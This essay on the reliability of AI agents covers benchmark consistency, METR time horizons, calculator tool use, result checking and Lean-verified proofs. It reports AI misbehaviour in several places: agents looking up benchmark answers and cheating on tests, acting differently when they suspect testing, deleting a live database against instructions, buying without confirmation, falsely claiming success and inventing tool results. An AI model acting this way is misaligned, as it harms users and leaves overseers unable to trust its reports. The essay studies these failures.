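| Measure | Lowest of 15 agents | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 17% | 80% |
| Same outcome in repeated runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Accuracy kept when tools fail | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
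| Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Discrimination | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Agents chose similar actions from run to run but carried them out in different orders. Most of them handled tool failures well. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning often hurt performance more than a tool failure did, and the effect was larger on GAIA than on τ-bench. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few sensible sequences of actions, while an agent that misreads a GAIA question can start a different search.

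Newer models were much better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models did worse than older ones. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence separated the two no better than chance. An agent's confidence would therefore be of limited help to a company that wanted to send only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer.

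Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The researchers keep safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide a rare disaster, but their safety score partly shares this weakness. It multiplies the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtracts the result from 1. One agent on the tracker scored 0.97 even though it broke a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.53. A small test may also miss a rare disaster entirely. If an agent did something terrible once in 1,000 airline tasks, a test of 130 runs would miss it 88% of the time.

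Rabanser and colleagues link their measures to some public failures. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator bought something without asking the user to confirm. They argue that systematic tests could have revealed each weakness before release. That is plausible, but they did not run their tests on these products, and it is easier to choose the right test once you know what went wrong.

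### A formula that counted unanimous tasks

The first version of the paper measured the consistency of outcomes with a formula that did not do what its authors intended. For each task, it divided the variance of the results by the largest variance possible at that success rate, and subtracted the ratio from 1. With results of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the largest variance is p(1 − p), where p is now the share of the K runs that succeeded. But the researchers used the version of the variance that statisticians use to estimate a whole population from a sample, which is larger by a factor of K/(K − 1). If the runs disagree at all, p(1 − p) cancels:

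$$1 - \frac{\frac{K}{K-1}\,p(1-p)}{p(1-p)} = -\frac{1}{K-1}$$

With five runs, this is −0.25 for any number of successes from one to four. The software replaced negative values with 0 and gave 1 to tasks on which all the runs agreed, so the average over a benchmark was the share of unanimous tasks. In the February post, outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75%, meaning that agents got the same result in all five runs on that share of tasks.

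Four readers independently noticed the mistake, and the final paper uses (2p − 1)² instead. With five runs, a task scores 1 if the runs are unanimous, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. Scores from the two versions are not comparable, so the rise in the top score from 75% to 0.87 is not evidence that agents became more consistent.

The new formula is gentler, and with only five runs it is slightly flattering. An agent that tosses a coin on every task ought to score 0, but five tosses rarely split evenly and can never split exactly in half. The average scores would be:

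| Chance of success on every task | Old formula, 5 runs | New formula, 5 runs | New formula, very many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

The Princeton University team says it aimed to describe the runs it observed, not to estimate what further runs would show. That is reasonable for comparing agents that each had five runs. But a buyer who wants to know how an agent will treat the next thousand customers needs the last column.

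The old measure, the share of unanimous tasks, had some use because it is easy to understand. People who read the formula as a smooth scale would have been misled more by its description than by the number. But both measures rise when an agent fails consistently, so the overall reliability score should not be read as a chance of success. The least accurate agent on the tracker succeeds on only 17% of tasks, yet it has an outcome consistency of 0.80 and an overall reliability score of 0.69.

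The team also found that agents had been able to look up the answers to GAIA. The folder an agent worked in contained a file with the correct answer. File paths revealed the benchmark's name, and many agents went straight to websites that host the questions and answers. Other faults lowered the agents' scores. For example, a missing piece of software made them fail every task that involved an Excel file. The main result still held after the team fixed the faults and added newer models. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

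### How many nines?

An agent that is right 99.9% of the time has "three nines", and one that is right 99.999% of the time has five. Rabanser and colleagues think that an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks needs three to five nines before its unpredictability stops mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. A tester would need 3,000 tasks without a failure to demonstrate three nines, and 300,000 to demonstrate five. Their two benchmarks have 191 tasks in total, so even a perfect score on both would not establish two nines (99%).

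They also explain how they could be wrong. Their choice of measures is partly subjective, though they fixed the list before running the experiments. Reliability may also be improving fast, even if accuracy is improving faster, since a straight line through their reliability scores would reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect the scores to follow that line, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

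METR's data offer a rough check on that expectation. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs for it, an approach it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It runs a model six times on each of its software tasks and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The horizon is measured in human time, and the model itself usually works for much less time.

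GPT-5's 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a collection of comments on the forum LessWrong. These two figures imply a β of about 0.81, which is enough to extend the curve:

| Required success rate | Longest task for GPT-5 (human time) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds |
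| 99.9% | 2 seconds |

Only the first two rows are METR's own estimates. METR declines to publish a 99% horizon because the estimate would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort it. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes. If so, the 90% horizon is probably shorter than nine minutes, because nine-minute tasks are barely easier for the model than 25-minute ones.

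Still, by this calculation, going from 99% to 99.9% shortens the longest manageable task by a factor of 17. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the task lengths in METR's November 2026 update double about every 3.6 months. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since those at 50% and 80% do. On these assumptions, an extra nine takes about 15 months, and each nine takes as long as the one before, much as Rabanser and colleagues expected. Agents would manage one-hour tasks with 99% success in the second half of 2027 and with 99.9% around the end of 2028. This forecast is much more hopeful than that of the Princeton researchers, but it depends on a trend that nobody has tested at such high success rates.

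The current figures are much higher than GPT-5's but less certain. In February 2026, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at 14.5 hours for 50% success and just over an hour for 80%. It then corrected a calculation error, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Models had by then solved nearly all of METR's tasks, so the tasks could barely distinguish good models from better ones. METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

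The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), replaced that set of tasks with one that includes much longer work. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. METR's headline figures are for 50% success. If GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by the same factor as for GPT-5 or Opus 4.6, it would be between three and seven hours.

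*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact although some come from a few attempts and others are guesses. Allowing for these errors changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The trend is therefore more trustworthy than any single horizon estimate, which is a problem for anyone deciding whether today's agent can handle a particular job.

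### Test tasks and everyday tasks

All these calculations assume that the test tasks resemble the work the agent will do, because the overall failure rate depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent fails on 0.1% of easy requests and 20% of hard ones. If 5% of requests are hard, it fails 1.1% of the time, and if half are hard, it fails 10% of the time. Intel and IBM disagreed over which numbers people divide, even though they knew exactly which divisions the Pentium got wrong.

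Nobody knows in advance what mix of tasks an assistant will be given. While revising its tasks, METR (2026) found that it needed to define more clearly which distribution of tasks it wanted to measure. A company could sample its own customers' past requests, and Rabanser and colleagues advise companies to build tests from their own data. But the mix changes as people use the assistant. People who find that it handles short letters well may start giving it contracts, so its failure rate can rise even though the model hasn't changed.

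Test tasks also tend to be tidier than real ones. METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a result that software can check, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that, at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's internal figure. Part of this gap may come from the extrapolation, which estimates METR horizons from a general index of model ability, but an error of that size would be much larger than the difference between one model generation and the next.

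Smaller trials support the same conclusion. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, some of its staff's actual work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of an employee. METR's November update includes tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The rule of three is of little use for such work, because reviewers may disagree about what counts as a failure.

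The agent may also cheat on the test. METR (2026) found that its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden answers. Some models show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, and may then behave differently than they would with a real user.

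## Does a calculator tool make the assistant as reliable as the calculator?

Developers can reduce an assistant's mistakes by giving exact work, such as arithmetic, to ordinary software through a tool call. That software may come with a specification, tests and even proofs. But the model still has to decide what to calculate and tell the user the answer.

Suppose a customer emails a lender: "The car costs $20,000 and I can put down $2,000. What would I pay each month over five years?" The lender charges 6% interest a year, or 0.5% a month. For a loan of P dollars at a monthly rate r, with n monthly payments, the payment is

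$$M = \frac{P\,r}{1 - (1 + r)^{-n}}$$

The right inputs are 18,000, 0.005 and 60, which give $347.99. An assistant takes six steps to get there:

| Step | What should happen | A possible mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether to use a tool | The model requests a calculation | It works out the payment itself |
| Choose the tool | It picks the loan calculator | It picks the savings calculator |
| Turn the email into inputs | It enters 18,000, 0.005 and 60 | It enters 20,000 and ignores the deposit |
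| Run the tool | The software returns 347.99 | The software has a fault |
| Read the result | The model accepts 347.99 | It prefers its own estimate |
| Report the result | It writes "$347.99 a month" | It writes "$374.99 a month" |

The calculator's guarantee covers only the calculation, not the numbers the model enters. If a customer asks about an $18,000 loan and the model enters 20,000, the calculator returns $386.66, the correct payment for a $20,000 loan. A schema can require the input to be a number, but it would accept either amount.

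If the model gets each of its five steps right 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, then

$$0.99^5 \approx 0.951 \qquad\qquad (0.99^5)^{20} \approx 0.366$$

It answers about 95% of requests correctly, but gets through twenty in a row only about 37% of the time.

Real mistakes don't follow this formula exactly. One confusing email may cause several mistakes at once. If all five mistakes always happened together, only 1% of requests would fail, and the model would get twenty in a row right 82% of the time. Models also catch some of their own mistakes, and correcting half of them at every step would raise the chance of twenty successes from 37% to 61%. But mistakes can also cluster in one kind of email. A model that always overlooks deposits will fail on every email that mentions one, so a lender whose customers usually pay a deposit would see far more failures than average.

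### How well do models calculate without tools?

The value of a calculator depends on how well the model would do alone, which varies a lot with how long it reasons before answering. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) counted an answer as correct only if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| GPT-5 | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
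|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum reasoning | 98.4% | 97.8% | 91.4% |
| Minimal reasoning | 76.6% | 14.2% | 6.6% |

With maximum reasoning, the other models did worse than GPT-5 on all three operations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, got 42.2% of the multiplications right.

*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested several models on adding two numbers of equal length and writing just the answer, with 100 sums for every length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most models made some mistakes at 20 digits. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In a misalignment error, the model shifts one of the numbers, so that 555,555 + 123,456 becomes 5,555,550 + 123,456. In a close carry error, it carries a 1 when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when the column adds up to 10.

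The carry errors looked largely independent, so if the chance of getting each close carry wrong is p, a sum with n close carries is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, as in the loan calculation. Misalignment errors clustered, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because it reads long numbers in groups of three digits.

Few people need to add 40-digit numbers, but small models fail on much shorter ones. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models nearly 17,000 multiplications, none harder than a three-digit number times a four-digit one. The models got between 25% and 61% right. When one of the Qwen models was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. In LaCour and colleagues' first study, most of the students who tried a faulty calculator accepted answers that were 15% too high, so almost everyone would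 probably miss an error of 1%.

The best models of late 2026 are probably better at arithmetic than these figures suggest, because the large models tested were from 2025. Still, Bie and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer errors when it could run code, usually a short program that added the numbers. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't use the tool or miscopied its answer.

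### Skipping the tool or choosing the wrong one

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured how often models fail at different points of a tool call. The test has 750 questions that require a tool, in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. Each tool returns a value that differs from the one a model might remember, such as an unexpected share price, so the answer shows whether the model used the tool's result. Two language models and a fixed set of rules voted on each answer. These are the results for four of the 19 models:

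| Model | Used the tool properly | Didn't call it | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.3% | 20.6% | 30.4% | 1.6% |

Grok 4.3 had the best score. The questions are deliberate traps, so models probably ignore results less often in ordinary use. But the traps can't explain the skipped calls, because the choice to call a tool comes before there is any result.

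Some models also call tools when they shouldn't. The larger Llama 3.1 model used one on 78% of the 250 questions that didn't need one. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) offered models only irrelevant tools, and leading models still called one 19.8% of the time on average.

Skipping a calculator does no harm if the model can do the sum correctly without it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) therefore compared each decision to call or skip the tool with what the model could do unaided. By this standard, between 26.5% and 54.0% of decisions on arithmetic questions were wrong, depending on the model, including both needless and missed calls. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 missed many calls that would have corrected its answers to word problems.

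Failing to use the calculator matters less in some settings. *WebChoreArena* (2025) gave web-browsing agents a calculator for 215 tasks that involved calculation, and their results barely changed. GPT-5 almost never used it. *WebChoreArena* suggests that recent models may already calculate well enough for such tasks.

### Wrong inputs and ignored results

A wrong input is harder to spot than a missing call because the tool still returns a normal-looking result. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) measured the damage by changing one input after an agent had sent it, such as by replacing London with Manchester in a weather request. The agent saw the result for Manchester and could still notice the problem and try again.

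The change raised the share of wrong final answers on the same tasks from 52.4% to 74.5%. When the altered call ran without an error message, the share rose by 44.7 percentage points. Language models that graded the same answers found an overall rise of only 2.5 points, because their answer key described each task but didn't give the correct values. The agents used models from around the time of GPT-4o. The agents' error rate was high even without tampering, partly because the test software didn't give them the names of the tools' inputs.

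A correct calculator call doesn't help a model that can't use the result. Wu and colleagues asked models to square numbers of up to 40 digits. With a calculator, four of the open models got almost all of the 1,000 problems right. A small Llama 3.2 model called the calculator every time and got none right. On a set of word problems, requiring this model to use the calculator corrected 10 wrong answers but made 219 correct ones wrong.

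A model can get the right result from a tool and still give a wrong answer. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) examined wrong answers to mathematics problems from four models that could run code. On each of four sets of problems, at least 15% of each model's errors were cases in which the code gave the right result but the model kept its own wrong answer. But a model shouldn't accept every result, because the code it wrote may solve the wrong problem.

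### Reporting results that don't exist

A model can also misreport what its tools did. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for values that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account, and made the tool fail every time. They counted an answer as dishonest if the model stated a value it didn't have or gave a false reason for not answering.

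Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers 14.1% of the time, and the rate depended mostly on how the tool failed. It was zero when the tool returned an error status and 45.3% when the tool returned the status "ok" but replaced the value with "[REDACTED]". Telling the model to write whether it had retrieved a usable value before answering cut the overall rate to 0.87%. Other instructions to check the result helped less, perhaps because they didn't give the model an accepted way to say that the tool had failed.

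Agents often claim to have finished work that they haven't. AppWorld is a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, with software that checks the apps' databases for success. On those tasks, according to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents that announce when they are done falsely claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. *RUIBench* (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on robot tasks, and they claimed success in 82.1% and 70.9% of their failed attempts, respectively. The agents often had the evidence that they had failed, since a fresh model that saw only the last images they had received recognised most of the false claims.

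The most serious misreport is a result from a tool that the model never ran. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. Gurram found that models also reported results from available tools without calling them, in 0% to 42.5% of runs depending on the model. This happened largely because the test software let a model write a tool request and a final answer in the same message, then accepted the answer without running the tool. Developers can prevent this by stopping the model after each request until the result arrives.

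OpenAI found a different case in GPT-5.1. A fault in training had rewarded the model for superficial use of its web browser, so it used the browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. This accounted for most of the model's deceptive behaviour after release.

Evidence about later models is thinner. *Why does Claude Code's Opus 4.8 fabricate tool results?* (2026) collects user reports of the model claiming success for commands and tests that never ran, but nobody has measured how common this is. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), citing Anthropic's own report on the models, says that on a related test Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of code 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This suggests that training can greatly reduce this kind of dishonesty, although the test doesn't directly measure invented tool results.

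### When the calculator is wrong

A tool can return a plausible wrong answer. *Tools Fail* (2024) gave five models, including GPT-4, arithmetic problems such as (2 + 3) × 5 along with the output of a deliberately broken calculator, which might show 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25. The models often accepted the wrong answer, but a short warning that the tool could be wrong helped them notice the error.

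Two years later, agents still miss many such errors. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models on 24 multi-step tasks, introducing at most one fault per run. When the tool returned an error message, agents treated it as a problem 91.3% of the time. When it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%, they did so 58.8% of the time. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked, so some apparent detections may have been false alarms.

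Reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. Asking two of the models to check each result made no detectable difference. Kraishan suggests that the warning worked in 2024 because models only had to judge one result, while these agents had to notice a fault in the middle of a longer task. In *When Tools Fail* (2026), a hint raised four open models' success rates with faulty tools by one to six percentage points, but none succeeded on more than 29% of tasks.

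These experiments used large errors. The Pentium's best-known wrong quotient was off by about 0.006%, and an agent would probably miss an error that small unless it repeated the calculation another way.

Tool makers can at least make failures obvious. The floating-point standard does this by returning NaN for 0 ÷ 0 and setting a flag. Software around a tool could check that a result has the expected form and return an error message if it doesn't. Sethi and colleagues' results suggest that models would then report these failures honestly. The check wouldn't catch a wrong number in the right format, so the tool still needs testing.

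### Should models leave the computing to software?

Many developers have the model interpret the request and ordinary software do the computing. The best argument for this is that the remaining mistakes are easier to find. If the model works out the loan payment itself, there may be no sign that a digit is wrong. But if it sends 20,000, 0.005 and 60 to a calculator, an employee can compare those numbers with the email and see that the deposit is missing. The calculator's guarantee also still holds when the company replaces the model, and the calculator's makers can test it separately.

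Software can take over other steps as well. A lender could make its program call the loan calculator for every payment question and copy the result into the reply. The model would then only have to turn the email into inputs. If it did that correctly 99% of the time, it would handle twenty requests in a row without an error 82% of the time instead of 37%. However, the lender has to know in advance which requests need which calculation, which is practical for a form about car loans but much less so for an assistant that accepts any question.

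The argument for using a calculator gets weaker as models improve at arithmetic. A model that reasons at length may do small sums so well that a calculator adds little. But GPT-5 got about one multiplication in 45 wrong even with maximum reasoning, and a calculator can do them all correctly with very little computation.

A calculator can't correct a misunderstanding of the problem or choose the right operation. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a Gemma model with a calculator got essentially all of its plain multiplications right. On word problems with large numbers, it used the calculator 94% of the time but got only 56% right. The best of the six open models got 65%. The researchers limited the length of the models' answers, which may have cut some reasoning short.

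*Learning to Use Tools* (2026) found a similar limit with Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The model often made calculation errors with both three and four numbers, but planning errors, which a calculator can't fix, were much more common with four. A short program that tries every combination would help, but the model or its developer has to recognise that the problem suits such a program.

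For many requests, no such program exists. If the customer asks whether the car loan is a good idea, software can calculate the monthly payment and the total interest. But the answer also depends on how secure the customer's job is and how much they need the car, and no calculator has a specification for judging those.

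## Can checking or voting make up for unreliable answers?

A company that can't make its assistant reliable may still be able to catch its mistakes before they do harm. It can check each answer, or ask the same question several times and take the most common answer. Engineers tried both methods on ordinary programs long before language models existed, and found that each works only under certain conditions.

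### Checking the answer instead of the program

In the late 1980s the computer scientists Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan proposed *result checking*, which means testing each output instead of proving that the program is correct. Under the definition in UC Davis' *Lecture 10*, a checker must always accept the output of a program that is correct on every input, and must reject a wrong output with very high probability. The definition places no conditions on how the program works, so people can check a program that nobody understands.

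Using a different calculation, such as substituting a solution back into its equation, is a better check than running the same program again. A second run may reveal a temporary hardware fault, but a mistake in the program will usually give the same wrong answer twice.

Some answers can't be checked by substitution. Suppose a teacher wants to split a class into two groups so that no two pupils who quarrel are together, and a program replies that this is impossible. The teacher has no reason to believe it. But if the program adds that Ann, Ben and Carla all quarrel with one another, anyone can see that two of them would have to share a group. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) call such an addition a certificate, and they know of more than a hundred methods that supply one with every answer. The user has to understand why the certificate proves the answer,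 but not how the program found it. Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the idea for their software library after finding a bug in one of its programs.

### Freivalds's test

The best-known quick check is for multiplying square matrices, which are tables of numbers with as many rows as columns. Multiplying two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. Faster methods exist, but they are more complicated, which leaves more room for bugs.

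Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, found a way to test a claimed product C without recomputing it. The checker picks a column r of random zeros and ones, and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr$$

Multiplying a matrix by a column takes only a million multiplications, and the test needs three such steps. Here is a small case in which one entry of C is wrong:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix} \qquad C = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 51 \end{pmatrix}$$

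The last entry should be 50. There are four possible columns r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The wrong product passes half the time. University of Washington's *Lecture 13* proves that no wrong product of any size can do better. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that isn't zero, say the one in row i and column j. C passes only if every entry of Dr is zero, including the i-th:

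$$d_{ij}r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} d_{ik}r_k = 0$$

Suppose the checker has already drawn every entry of r except r_j. The sum of the other terms is then fixed, and only one value of r_j can cancel it. Since r_j is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the equation holds at most half the time.

A correct matrix product always passes the check, and a wrong one has at most a 1 in 2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of passing twenty rounds. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, twenty rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, 6% of the number needed to recompute the product. With floating-point numbers, the checker also has to allow for rounding, so it can miss very small errors.

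The one-in-a-million figure comes from the checker's random choices, so it holds for every pair of matrices, whereas the estimates of how often the Pentium would fail depended on which numbers people used.

### A checker inside the chip

After the Pentium recall, *Reflections on the Pentium division bug* (Blum and Wasserman, 1996) proposed building checkers into processors to test multiplications and divisions as the chip ran and correct any wrong results. The checkers would catch errors from any cause during the chip's life, including manufacturing defects, which a proof of the design can't rule out.

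You can check a division by multiplying the quotient by the divisor, as Coe did to expose the Pentium's error. Even a correct quotient may not return exactly the original number, because it is rounded. In an introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman did the same division on a cheap eight-digit calculator, multiplied back and got 4,195,834.8 instead of 4,195,835. A checker therefore needs a tolerance. In double precision, rounding causes a relative error of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the Pentium's error here was about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so the two are easy to tell apart.

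The chip could correct the error by multiplying both numbers by 15/16 and dividing again. The multiplication leaves the quotient unchanged, apart from rounding, but moves the divisor away from the dangerous values on Coe's list.

Checks that use random numbers may be too slow for a program that has to respond immediately. Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggested generating the random numbers in advance and storing them.

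### A proof that nobody had read

Mathematicians now use the same principle for proofs that are too long to read. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on one line, except for those at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The function's zeros determine how the prime numbers are distributed.

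The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis has 17 million lines, and someone who read one line per second without sleeping would need over six months to finish it. But Alpöge released it in Lean, a language that lets a fairly small program, the *kernel*, check every step of a proof. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), a second checker called nanoda, which other programmers had written independently, accepted the whole proof the same day in less than 28 minutes.

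The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same file. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proved matched the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Several checkers had accepted the proof, working from a plain exported copy so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

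None of this required anyone to trust Claude or follow its argument. Langley (2026) explains in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists. People are still working out why Claude's proof succeeds. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page guide to it in ordinary mathematical language, written with the help of AI. The guide's November draft still relied on thirteen numbered hypotheses that it did not prove outright.

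AI has also made formal proofs much faster to write. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) uses the rule of thumb that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook takes a person 40 hours. It assumes that a research page takes 20 times as long, so formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper on the equations of fluid flow would take a person 132,800 hours. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the system may have run many agents at once, but no plausible correction would eliminate the difference.

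### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

A Lean kernel checks that a proof establishes a given formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement expresses the theorem they care about.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, shows how easily a theorem can be misstated in Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A two-line Lean version that refers to natural numbers looks right, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be worse. If the statement's conditions contradicted each other, Lean would accept a proof, but the theorem would apply to nothing.

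The Riemann proof was a favourable case for checking. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published a formal statement of the hypothesis in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year earlier, so they had no stake in whether Claude's proof would pass. Experts had also carefully examined Mathlib's version of the statement.

Other statements are much harder to check. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about symmetry, but the formal statement depended on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them. OpenAI's release of mathematics papers in October 2026 included 290 results with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that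 a paper came with Lean code might have assumed so.

A formal proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about fluid flow does not correspond to its written one. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean succeeds if Lean accepts the result, so it can replace a faulty step with a different one that works. The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This criticism doesn't undermine the theorem, since a valid proof of the right statement is enough, but it means that readers can't rely on the written proof just because Lean accepted the formal one. Users of assistants face the same problem when a model writes code that passes its tests and then explains the code wrongly.

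### When the checker is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. Both Lean and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. Nanoda made that check but had an unrelated bug, and the disproof contained an expression that got past both.

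A second checker does help, although the Collatz case shows that it offers no guarantee. In Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival system Isabelle, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. He compared a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere and that breaks down when you need it. Two days later, de Moura reported that an AI system from OpenAI had found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them.

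Rare bugs in a proof checker matter more when an AI writes the proofs. A person writing an honest proof would almost never hit such a bug by accident, but a system that tries anything the checker might accept could find it. When writing *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) had not yet seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked. The possibility still led Breitner to supervise Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker never accepts a false theorem.

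That proof assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent, and Lean's official kernel checked it. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, de Moura (2026) adds that the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have bugs. A second version, con-ron, is therefore written in another programming language and depends on different software. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. McConnell and colleagues had already pointed out in 2010 that a checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks, and so easier to prove correct.

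### Which requests can people check this way?

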